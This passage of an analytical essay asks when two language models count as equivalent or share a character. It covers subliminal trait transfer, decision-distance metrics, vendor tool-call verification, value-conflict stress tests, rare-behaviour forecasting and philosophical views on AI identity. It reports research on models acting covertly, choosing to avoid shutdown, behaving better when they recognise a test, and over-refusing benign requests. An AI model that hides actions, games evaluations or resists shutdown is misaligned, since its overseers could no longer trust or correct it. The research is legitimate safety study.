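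The researchers looked for references to the traits by inspecting the most common outputs, asking a judge model, and putting the data in a model's prompt instead of training on it. None of these methods reliably found any. Any sensible rule for sorting outputs by meaning would treat one arbitrary list of numbers as equivalent to another, so the owl-loving teacher and the ordinary model would count as paraphrase equivalent on requests for numbers. Their answers to questions about animals clearly differ. Their number sequences also differ, but only in ways that a comparison of exact texts could detect.

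Some of this difference is simply in how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a teacher's sequences started with each number, then built artificial sequences by drawing every number independently at those frequencies. Training on the artificial sequences produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in small models from the Pythia family, but only 5 to 36 per cent in models from the OLMo family. In the larger chat models that Cloud and colleagues studied, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so there the order seems to matter too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced most of the transfer to *divergence tokens*, the few places in the data where a teacher's next token would depend on which trait it has.

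In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, traits passed reliably only between models with the same starting point, meaning the same initial weights, or base models that already behaved very similarly. The one pair of different GPT models that passed on preferences to each other was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share their initial weights. A theorem in the paper explains why a shared start helps. Suppose that teacher and student begin with the same weights and that a small training step moves the teacher's weights by d. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs on any data then differ from the student's by Jd, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The product of that movement with the teacher's is

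dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and moves partly along that change unless the outputs on those data are identical. The argument holds even if the data are unrelated to the trait, but it requires both models to have the same J, which in general they have only if they start from the same weights.

Later studies disagree about how strict the condition is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between an OLMo and a Qwen model in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student got better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, but a student with a different base model did not. But Tang and colleagues detected transfer between small models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures,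 though it was usually far weaker. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97 per cent of students named the teacher's animal more often than any control did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those students. When the initial weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19 per cent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for teacher-student pairs with the same base model when the student learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of its text. A developer who trains a successor this way may therefore pass on traits that no comparison of the meaning of the predecessor's answers would reveal, even if the successor starts from new weights.

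It is less clear how much of a character can pass this way. Most of the experiments concern favourite animals, trees or colours. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up traits similar to the teacher's, such as a preference for a related colour, so the copy need not be exact. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that, because the teachers usually like the thing in question, these studies cannot show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept. A student that names owls more often may have become more likely to mention them without liking them.

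## When do two models make the same consequential choices?

Two models are decision-equivalent if they take each possible action with the same probability when the choice is consequential. Many users would mind if a model handling their company's payments paid a forged invoice, for example, but few mind which animal it names as its favourite.

### Turning the definition into a measurement

A tester who wants to measure decision equivalence has to choose:

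- a set of situations, such as 500 emails in which a supplier asks for money
- a list of possible actions
- a rule for reading the action from the transcript, the record of everything the model wrote and every command it issued
- a weight for each situation, according to how much is at stake.

Suppose a supplier writes that its bank details have changed and asks a company's AI assistant to send £8,000 to the new account. A rule for deciding whether two models made the same choice should check each transcript for a payment command, because a model may claim to have paid without doing so. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes simple deceptions, such as pretending to have completed a task, as the most common scheming failures in deployed models.

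The list of actions can decide the result. Here are the probabilities for an old model and its replacement:

| Action | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Pays at once | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Asks the owner first | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Refuses | 0.20 | 0.70 |

If the tester counts "pays at once", "asks first" and "refuses" as separate actions, the total variation distance between the two models is 0.50. If the tester merges "asks first" and "refuses" into "doesn't pay at once", the distance is 0. That merger makes sense if the email is a fraud and the owner checks carefully, since the money is equally safe with either model. But if the supplier is genuine, the merger hides that the owner has to make the payment by hand 70 per cent of the time with one model and 20 per cent with the other. Merging "pays at once" and "asks first", because both can lead to payment, leaves the distance at 0.50. Since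 merging can never increase the distance, a tester can keep the longer list, report its distance as an upper limit, and leave readers to merge actions for their own purposes.

Weights can change which of two candidates looks closer to the old model. Suppose half the situations are room bookings and half are invoices. Candidate X is 0.40 from the old model on bookings and 0 on invoices, while candidate Y is 0 on bookings and 0.20 on invoices. In a plain average, Y is closer (0.10 against 0.20). If an invoice counts nine times as much as a booking, X is closer (0.04 against 0.18). The distance also ignores direction. A model that pays forged invoices 20 percentage points less often than the old model is as far from it as one that pays them 20 points more often.

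### Equal rates with different choices

Many evaluations report only how often a model does something, but two models with the same rate can still make different choices. Suppose two models each face the same 100 requests to delete a file. Model A deletes the file in requests 1 to 25 and model B in requests 26 to 50. Both have a deletion rate of 25 per cent, but they choose differently in half of the requests. If two models have rates p and q, the share of situations in which they choose differently can range from the difference between p and q to the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. For two rates of 25 per cent, the range is 0 to 50 per cent.

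Accuracy scores are rates too. If a compressed copy of a model gets 50 questions wrong that the original got right, and 50 right that the original got wrong, its accuracy is unchanged even though 100 of its answers have changed. That may be fine for a quiz, but a company that had checked the original's answers to its most important questions would have to check them again.

Comparing the models case by case can also exaggerate a difference. Two copies of a model that deletes the file with probability 0.25 in every situation disagree 37.5 per cent of the time, like two runs of model P in the backup example. A tester therefore needs several runs per situation, or at least a measure of how often the old model disagrees with itself.

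### Tool calls from the same weights

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has a test that compares models' actions directly. It publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and other companies sell access to them. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that performance varied between these vendors and that customers had no easy way to check it. Moonshot's verifier sends a vendor a fixed set of conversations, each with a list of available tools such as a web search, and checks whether the vendor's model calls a tool in the same conversations as the model on Moonshot's own service.

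The main measure is an F1 score, which is twice the number of conversations in which both services called a tool, divided by the total number of calls by the two services. It is 1 if they called tools in the same conversations. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which adapts the test for another evaluation program, gives 0.73 as the rough threshold for acceptance.

In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running the test on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Each column below covers about 4,000 requests to Kimi K2:

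| | Moonshot's service | vLLM at first | vLLM after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid tool calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

The engineer traced the early failures to the software around the model. The software left out the marker that signals the start of the model's reply, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. It also turned empty messages in the conversation history into stray code, and discarded some valid tool calls because the model had labelled them in a slightly different format. None of these faults involved the weights, but a customer would have seen a model that seldom used its tools.

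After the repairs, vLLM made slightly more tool calls than Moonshot's service, and the F1 score for their agreement on when to call a tool was 0.84. The precision and recall in the post imply that both services called a tool in about 1,086 requests, only vLLM in about 239, and only Moonshot's service in about 188. They therefore chose differently on about 427 requests, more than one in ten.

Chance could explain some of this. Suppose a service always calls a tool on 800 of 4,000 requests, does so half the time on another 1,000, and never does on the rest. Two runs of this service would make about 1,300 calls each and share about 1,050 of them, for an F1 score of 0.81. Moonshot's service might therefore also score 0.84 when compared with itself. The post includes no such comparison, so it does not show whether the two services still differed in when they called a tool.

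The contents of the calls differed. Nearly a quarter of vLLM's calls were invalid, and the engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this by blocking the tokens that would name an unavailable tool. The F1 score does not reflect the difference because it counts every call as the same action, whether or not the call is valid and whether it searches for flights or hotels. EvalScope keeps the official calls in its data so that future measures can compare their contents.

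Moonshot's Kimi team later extended the verifier and described the changes in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Many of the complaints the team received were caused by wrong temperature and top-p settings, so the new version checks the settings before it tests anything else. It also includes competition mathematics with very long answers, because short tests can miss the damage done by quantization. The full set of tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

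### Choices between conflicting values

Software can read a tool call from a transcript, but a choice between two values is harder to classify because somebody has to judge which value an answer favours. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) made such judgements on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They were looking for faults in model specs, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave, and suspected that models would disagree most where the specs were unclear.

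They generated the situations in four steps:

1. They took a list of 3,307 values that earlier researchers had found in Claude's conversations with real users, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty".
2. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values. For each pair, one of three models (Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or OpenAI's o3) wrote a user's request that could not fully satisfy both values.
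3. For each request, they added two versions in which the user clearly leans towards one of the values. In one example, a user wants a paragraph for the company's board which promises that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats.
4. They removed refusals and incomplete texts, which left more than 410,000 scenarios. Their headline counts refer to a more varied subset of 300,000.

Twelve models answered each request: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each value in a scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). A model then matched each real answer to the closest description. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because models give inconsistent scores when asked for them directly.

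The disagreement on a scenario is the standard deviation of the models' scores for whichever of the two values has the larger spread, and it counts as high if it is at least 1.5. Six models scoring 1 and six scoring 4 would give exactly 1.5. If eleven of twelve models gave the same score, the disagreement would be high only if they were at one end of the scale and the twelfth was at the other, so high-disagreement scenarios are mostly ones where the models split into groups.

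In more than 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios, at least one pair of models differed significantly, and in more than 70,000, most of the models diverged. Even closely related models often disagreed. After filtering out similar scenarios, Zhang and colleagues had 9,245 with high disagreement between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, and 21,953 between o3 and the smaller o4-mini.

The models differed in several ways:

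- *Refusals.* On the high-disagreement scenarios, o3 refused outright far more often than the others, while Claude models usually gave a reason or offered an alternative.
- *Outliers.* Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often gave answers at least 4 points away from those of nine or more other models. Grok 4 tended to comply where others held back, and told an undecided voter to vote for Kamala Harris. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to hold back where others complied. It was one of three Claude models that declined to write a grieving user a letter in the voice of their dead father.
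- *Values.* Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini and Grok emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. For other values, such as business effectiveness, the developer made little difference, but one model could express the value 4.5 times as often as another.

Some of these differences come from the deployed system rather than the weights. Claude 4 Opus refused many more requests about biology than Claude 4 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a separate safety filter that Anthropic ran with Opus. In one case, a user asked for a study plan for synthetic biology and got a refusal.

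Models that shared a spec did not always choose alike. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether answers from the five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published spec. All five complied 76 per cent of the time in a random sample of scenarios, but only 18 per cent of the time in scenarios where they disagreed strongly. Models can also comply in different ways. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to stay safe. A developer who checks only whether a successor follows the same spec as its predecessor would miss this difference.

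The judges also often disagreed, with each pair giving the same verdict on only 68 to 77 per cent of answers. For example, one answer outlined a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had requested. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that this broke the spec's rules on factual accuracy, while o3 judged that the answer contained nothing false. If a judge model decides which action each output counts as, two models that match under one judge could differ under another.

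The study is good evidence that models make different choices under pressure, but the researchers designed its scenarios to cause conflict, so it doesn't measure how often models would differ in ordinary use. Each model has only one score per value in each scenario, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between a model's own answers. The scores measure which value an answer favours rather than what it does, so two answers could both score 4 for user autonomy although one completes the task and the other explains how the user could do it.

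Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) report a similar contrast on a much smaller scale in *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models 21 prompts, some of which contained a false premise, such as a request to plan a drone flight over a flat Earth. The large models scored similarly on abstract reasoning, but their scores for resisting false premises ranged from 0.25 for Grok 4 to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.1 and a Llama model. Claude Opus 4.1 was the only judge, so its own perfect score deserves some caution.

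### Choices that are too rare to observe

Outside a stress test, dangerous choices may be so rare that neither of two models makes one during a small test.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from prompts on which nothing has gone wrong yet. They start with a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that one answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A prompt that gets a refusal every time in a small test may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. The method has three steps:

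1. Measure the elicitation probability of each prompt in a test set.
2. Take the ten highest and work out how quickly they rise towards the top of the list.
3. Extend this trend to the larger number of prompts expected in real use.

The trend is a power law, which Jones and colleagues derive from the statistics of extreme values. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. For large n,

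−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the tester estimates from the ten highest values. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −log Q by the same factor. The table shows how this works for two invented models. The factor is 0.5 for model A and 0.8 for model B:

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability, A | Highest elicitation probability, B |
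|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 360 |

In a test of 1,000 prompts, models A and B would look equally safe, since neither is likely to show the behaviour and their worst prompts are equally risky. Among 100,000 prompts, A's worst is about 36 times as risky as B's. Jones and colleagues made forecasts for one model at a time, but a tester could compare two models' trends in this way.

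To check the method, they generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used small sets of prompts to forecast the results for much larger ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all their settings, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. Their method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of forecasts, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped distribution to all the prompts.

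Another experiment is closer to decision equivalence. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 different system prompts, each setting it up as an assistant with a particular job and personality. The model then chose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as increasing its own power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. For questions on which no system prompt in the test set had made that choice more likely than not, the average error was 0.14. The simpler method was off by 0.12 and 0.18, respectively.

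These forecasts assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which would not hold if attackers adapted to the model or if people found new uses for it. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to be riskiest in the test set. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does in a real task. Most of the experiments used the model's own probabilities for a particular text, which many services hide from outsiders. When Jones and colleagues instead sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt, they correctly predicted in 75 per cent of cases whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 0.5.

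A forecast is also a rate, so two models with matching forecasts may fail on different prompts. One might be unsafe for customers who ask about medicines and the other for customers who ask about pesticides.

### Models that recognise a test

A comparison can also go wrong if a model recognises a test and behaves differently. OpenAI studied this with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. They measured *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters for its task. They trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

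After this training, the models also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they were being tested. When the researchers removed these passages from the reasoning, covert actions increased, and when they added such passages, covert actions decreased. The lower rates may therefore be partly due to the models recognising more tests.

Suppose that a model acts covertly in 1 per cent of cases when it recognises a test and in 20 per cent otherwise. If it recognises half of the tests, its measured rate is 10.5 per cent. If further training raises the share of tests it recognises to 95 per cent and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to about 2 per cent. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, both versions would act covertly 20 per cent of the time. A third model that never recognises tests and acts covertly in 2 per cent of all cases would score about the same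 as the retrained model, although it is a tenth as likely to act covertly in real use.

Testers can make this less likely by using situations that resemble real use. On an internal OpenAI evaluation with conversations representative of real ChatGPT traffic, the same training reduced deception only from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI warns that this reduction isn't directly comparable with the roughly thirtyfold one above because the evaluation uses a different method. The company doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller, but recognition of tests is one possible reason.

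Testers can also compare two models separately on transcripts where the reasoning mentions a test and on those where it doesn't. This requires access to the reasoning. Apollo had that access for o3 and o4-mini under a special arrangement, but ordinary customers don't. The reasoning must also reveal what influenced the choice, and a model might respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. OpenAI found that ordinary training to improve a model's abilities makes it recognise more tests. A more capable successor may therefore score better than its predecessor on a test of covert actions even if the two would behave the same in real use.

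## Which kind of sameness does a claim of shared character need?

A developer may say that a new model has its predecessor's character, but none of the four grades is defined in terms of character. Testing the claim requires choosing a grade, and the choice depends on what character is.

Philosophers often treat character traits as dispositions, meaning tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. A disposition concerns what would happen as well as what has happened, so a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, describe the characters that language models simulate as person-like things that at least appear to have stable behavioural and psychological dispositions. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, starts from a remark that users make when an unfamiliar answer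 sounds like Anthropic's model. Loi argues that if people can still recognise such answers after a researcher has removed the brand name and the well-known phrases, the best explanation may be an organised set of dispositions that runs through many tasks and supports predictions about new ones. Loi does not claim that anyone has shown this, and allows that many such judgements may rest on a stereotype.

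Developers also use the word "character". Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in *Where is the Mind?* that Claude's constitution, the document that guides its training at Anthropic, explicitly describes a character and a set of values. OpenAI's nearest counterpart is the model spec against which Zhang and colleagues checked five models. Documents like these describe what a developer is aiming for, but they do not define when two models have the same character. Models can follow the same spec and still answer differently.

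### Too strict or too weak

A grade of equivalence is too strict for a claim of shared character if a model fails it when compared with itself, because a model presumably has the same character as itself. It is too weak if two models that plainly differ in character pass it.

With identical settings, every model is at distance zero from itself in exact answers, meanings and actions, so only greedy equivalence, which rounding errors disturb, would fail a self-comparison. But people attribute one character to a model across a range of conditions, and do not think it acquires new values when the operator moves it to another type of chip. A useful self-comparison therefore includes some harmless changes, and the tester has to say which changes count as harmless. In clear cases, the tester can rely on people's judgements, which are firmer than any theory of character, and should reject a theory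 that conflicts with them. This avoids the apparent circularity of needing a theory of character to choose the changes.

Here are one harmless change and one pair of different characters for each grade:

| Grade | Harmless change that makes a model fail | Different characters that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | more users on the same server | two models whose most probable reply to an angry customer is the same apology, which one gives 99 per cent of the time and the other 51 per cent, with insults otherwise |
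| Sampling | a missing space at the start of every answer | none, if the claim covers every prompt |
| Paraphrase | a search tool that supplies today's news | two models that give the same bad news, one gently and one coldly |
| Decision | a reworded system prompt that tips the choice between two equally good restaurants | two models that refuse the same requests, one kindly and one with contempt |

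Greedy equivalence fails both requirements, so it cannot support a claim about character. For paraphrase and decision equivalence, the failures in the middle column come from the prompts. A question about today's news tests what a model knows, and a choice between two equally good restaurants doesn't test character. Leaving out such prompts removes these failures. The failures in the right-hand column are harder to fix because they come from what each grade discards, and people disagree about whether the discarded part belongs to character.

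### What a model does when values conflict

In most situations, a model's values make no visible difference. An honest assistant and a manipulative one will both explain photosynthesis correctly, because neither gains anything by doing otherwise. A model's values show when they conflict, as when the user in the scenario by Zhang and colleagues wants a board paper without caveats. On one view, a model's character is the way it settles such conflicts, and the rest is presentation. On this view, two models that settle every such conflict the same way share a character, so decision equivalence is enough to support the claim.

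This view fits some philosophers' accounts of what to count as a mind. Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman (2025) start from interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Goldstein and Lederman look for entities whose behaviour one can predict from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires. If two models are decision-equivalent, none of their choices would give an observer reason to attribute different desires to them. The view also has a practical advantage, because a company whose assistant pays invoices bears the cost of the payments whatever wording the assistant uses to announce them.

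Suppose a user plans to remortgage the family home to open a restaurant. Two models advise against it, and both help with the loan application when the user insists. One goes through the cash flow, asks how long the family could manage without an income, and says it hopes to be wrong. The other remarks that people who ask this question have usually ignored better advice already. The decision distance between the models is zero, but few users would say they have the same character.

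A defender of the view can reply that contempt is also a choice, one that ranks candour, or perhaps amusement, above kindness. If so, the tester should add tone to the list of actions. That reply works, but it changes the claim to cover how the model speaks as well as what it does. Once somebody has published the list of actions, decision equivalence is enough to support a claim about values, but not a claim about character that users will take to include manner.

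### How a model speaks

The case for including manner is that people recognise it, often before they know anything about a model's values. Loi compares it with a guitarist's style. An experienced listener can tell that an unfamiliar solo sounds like David Gilmour of Pink Floyd, and a good imitator can sustain the style in a new composition instead of only repeating well-known phrases, as a poor one does.

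Loi likewise separates Claude's verbal habits, such as the phrase "load-bearing", and the public stereotype built on them from the wider pattern that might lie behind them. In this example, the wider pattern would be a tendency to look for the point on which an argument depends and to mark it explicitly, with or without the phrase. Manner in this sense includes what a model notices in a user's message, how it judges what it notices, and what kind of reply it treats as fitting.

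Paraphrase equivalence keeps part of this. If one model picks out the weak premise in an argument and another praises the conclusion, their answers differ in meaning. It discards tone and rhythm, though, unless the sorting rule takes them into account. The two receptionists at the clinic show how much can disappear. Suppose that they handle patients without appointments as follows:

| | Fits patient in, warmly | Fits patient in, curtly | Turns patient away, warmly | Turns patient away, curtly |
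|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Receptionist B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Both models fit in 70 per cent of patients, so their distance in decisions is 0. If the tester sorts by decision and manner together, the distance is (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.70. A claim about voice needs this kind of rule, which sorts answers by meaning and manner but ignores the exact words. Merging classes never increases the distance, so the result lies between the distance in meanings and the distance in exact answers. The claim is therefore stricter than paraphrase equivalence and looser than sampling equivalence. Somebody has to decide which manners to distinguish, and raters may agree less about whether an answer is warm than about whether the patient got an appointment.

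A parody is a good test of this position. If someone told another company's model to use all of Claude's favourite phrases, a program that counts phrases might be unable to tell the two apart. The imitation would probably fail when the model had to disagree with the user, explain something technical or answer in one line. Loi names the same settings as a check on researchers who adjust a model's internal activity to make it sound more like Claude. If the adjustment adds warmth and stock phrases but has no effect in these settings, it controls presentation rather than character. The opposite mismatch occurs when a Claude model is told to answer in single words and shows little of its usual voice, although its weights are unchanged.

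A fair comparison of voices therefore needs tasks that can be answered in different styles. Loi's proposed test of whether Claude's voice is recognisable would also work here. Raters who do not know the source give graded scores to answers from unfamiliar tasks, with branding and familiar phrases removed, and their agreement has to exceed a suitable baseline. But a good result would not show that two models have the same values, since a fraudster can learn to sound like a kind family doctor.

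### Everything a model might say

Every rule for sorting answers discards differences that someone judged unimportant, and that judgement may be wrong, as the owl-loving teacher's number sequences showed. A summary of typical behaviour can also miss rare acts that reveal character, such as a colleague forging one signature in twenty years. Sampling equivalence avoids both problems. If it holds for every prompt, no sorting rule can reveal a difference between the two models, so they cannot differ in any trait that shows in behaviour.

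The difficulty appears when two copies of the same weights run at different temperatures, one at 1 and the other at 0.5. In the textbook example with four possible next words, the two copies are 0.15 apart on a single token. If an answer consisted of 100 independent tokens with these probabilities, the distance between whole answers would be above 0.9, and a judge who knew both distributions could correctly identify which copy wrote an answer at least 95 per cent of the time. Yet few people would say that changing the temperature had replaced the model's character.

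Temperature can nevertheless change what a model does. Take the old model from the invoice example, and suppose that a single token settles its choice. Changing the temperature has these effects:

| Temperature | Pays at once | Asks the owner | Refuses | Distance from temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

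The model ranks actions in the same order at all three temperatures, but at temperature 2 it pays twice as many doubtful invoices as at 1. One can describe temperature as a circumstance, like tiredness in a person. Someone who makes more mistakes when tired is still the same person, and how they behave when tired is one of their dispositions. A tester who compares weights should therefore run both models at the same temperature, and preferably at several. When the comparison is between deployed systems, the owner of the invoices is right to count the extra payments as a difference between them.

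If the tester matches the settings, the copy passes, so a defender of sampling equivalence can answer the temperature case. The standard is still too strict for successors. A border-input test can often detect a single step of training on one example, so on this view a developer could change a model's character by teaching it one fact. Loi holds that different weights, and even a human imitator, can express the same character. Keeling and Street leave open whether a large model and a smaller one trained to copy it could have dispositions similar enough for one character to continue across both. Requiring sampling equivalence would rule this out by definition. A proof of sampling equivalence, such as the one for speculative decoding, is sufficient evidence of shared character, but a successor can share its predecessor's character without being sampling-equivalent to it.

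### Why a model chooses as it does

All four grades compare outputs. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, writing about computer models of the mind, distinguished weak equivalence from strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. One program might multiply by looking up answers in a table that ends at 12 × 12, and another by repeated addition. Up to 12 × 12, they are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

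People who count reasons as part of character want something like strong equivalence. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who never overcharges inexperienced customers because honesty is good for business. An observer who sees only the prices cannot tell this shopkeeper from one who believes cheating is wrong, but most people would say they differ in character. If so, no amount of agreement in behaviour can establish that two models share a character.

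Two models might both refuse to falsify a patient's record, one because a false record could harm the patient and the other because the request contains the word "falsify". They agree on every test prompt that uses the word, but when a user asks them to "tidy up" the record before an inspection, only the second complies. The multiplication programs also differ at 13 × 7, where the table has no entry. In both pairs, the difference in procedure matters because it predicts a difference in behaviour outside the list, which a larger prompt set would have exposed.

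Two models could behave identically in every possible situation and still work differently inside. Interpretationists would say that such models have the same beliefs and desires. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe this view as holding that attitudes depend on patterns in a system's behaviour as a whole and not on particular internal states. Other philosophers require more than matching behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine internal representations as well as dispositions to act. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of a model that refers to something a user mentioned earlier. An interpretationist might attribute a belief to the model on that evidence, while a representationalist would also look for an internal representation that has the right content and plays a part in the processing.

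Nobody can test two models in every possible situation, so the disagreement hardly affects any claim a tester could make. Evidence about the inside of a model is still useful because it may help predict untested behaviour. Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery, by comparing the activity when the model shows the trait with the activity when it does not. Loi explains that this direction, a *persona vector*, helps predict when the model is about to flatter, and that researchers can strengthen or weaken the trait by pushing the activity along the direction or against it.

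Loi also warns against treating such a vector as a compact version of the character. Researchers construct it from a contrast they chose, and its meaning is relative to one model, so they cannot simply look for the old model's vector in the successor. Outsiders have no access to Claude's internal activity. Failing to find a compact mechanism would not show that the character is unreal, since the character's causes may be spread over many parts of the network or depend on the prompt.

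### Sharing a character without being the same entity

The claim that a new model is "still Claude" can mean that it has the same character or that it is the same individual. In the abstract of *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the things we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, terms meant to leave open whether these are genuine mental states. He identifies these quasi-agents with threads, which are virtual entities bound to the memory of a conversation, rather than with the model or the hardware.

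Beckmann and Butlin report some of his reasons. One model can behave in very different ways in different contexts, so it is hard to describe as one individual. It is also hard to identify the individual with the hardware, since one turn of a conversation may run in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip handles many conversations at once. Threads also survive a change of model partway through. Beckmann and Butlin find it more plausible that the individual is one model running in one conversation, whatever the hardware. They argue that the network carries far more information from token to token than the written transcript contains. By their count, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions when it predicts what follows the 101st token. If they are right, a new individual begins whenever another model takes over the conversation.

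They also consider views that give the persona a role, including one on which a single individual spans all the stretches of conversation in which the same model has the same persona. Even on this view, a successor with new weights would be a new individual, however closely its behaviour matched the old model's. But on Chalmers's view, a successor that takes over an existing conversation continues the same individual, even if its character is quite different.

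Sameness of character and sameness of individual can therefore each occur without the other. Two conversations with the same weights at the same settings have the same distribution of answers to every prompt, but most of these theories count two individuals. Keeling and Street give the example of the Dread Pirate Roberts in William Goldman's novel *The Princess Bride*, a role that passes from one man to the next. The character continues as long as each new man has enough of the relevant dispositions. Loi suggests that users may be attached to the character and not to whatever persists beneath it, which would explain why some protest when a developer retires a model.

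### Which identity do models prefer?

*The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six ways to draw the boundary of an AI system's identity: the single conversation, the weights, all the running copies together, the family of successive versions, the character, and the model together with its memory, tools and social setting.

In one of the experiments connected with this work, the researchers wrote seven descriptions of what a model is and gave a model one of them as its system prompt. They told it that they might switch its identity, and asked it to rate each description as a replacement on a scale from −2 to +2. The descriptions came in random order under neutral labels. Fifteen models from six companies took part, with ten trials for each combination. These are the average ratings, leaving out the ones that models gave to the description they already had:

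| Description | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The model is its weights | +0.59 |
| The same description in other words | +0.58 |
| The model is its character, a pattern of dispositions | +0.58 |
| The model is a professional in a role | −0.02 |
| The model is a member of a research collaboration | −0.81 |
| A list of rules for behaviour | −0.96 |
| The weights description with contradictions added | −1.72 |

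Models thus rated character as highly as weights, and their ratings depended more on the content of the descriptions than on the wording. A second experiment compared all six boundaries in 13 models. When the system prompt contained only a name and the words "an AI assistant", 11 models favoured character, which had an average rating of 4.1 out of 5. But the preference was easy to change. Models that started with one of the six identities gave that identity an average rating between 4.49 and 4.96, and chose it as their favourite in 75 to 96 per cent of trials.

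These ratings are weak evidence about what a model is. They depend heavily on the system prompt, since the identity the researchers assigned accounted for 15 to 55 per cent of the variation in a model's ratings. They also reflect training in how to talk about the subject. Several developers' specs encourage models to hedge when describing themselves, so a model's answer may repeat its developer's policy. Loi adds that a model's adopting a boundary does not make that boundary real.

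Self-report is also too weak a test of shared character. In the second experiment, the ratings of different models had an average correlation of 0.83, even though the models came from companies whose products make quite different choices. A successor and its predecessor could both report that they are their character, and describe it the same way, while one of them paid forged invoices. A model's self-description is still behaviour, and users may care if it changes, so the prompt set can include questions about it, but these cannot replace questions about what the model does.

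### How much difference, and in which situations?

Behaviour can vary without a change in character. A generous person sometimes walks past a beggar, and a model may refuse a borderline request in 60 per cent of answers to one wording and 66 per cent to another. Keeling and Street compare conversations with language models to Dungeons and Dragons, in which players may develop their characters in surprising ways, but only within limits. A player can have a rambling philosophical bard change his mind about his queen, but having him discuss the Navier–Stokes equations would break the pretence.

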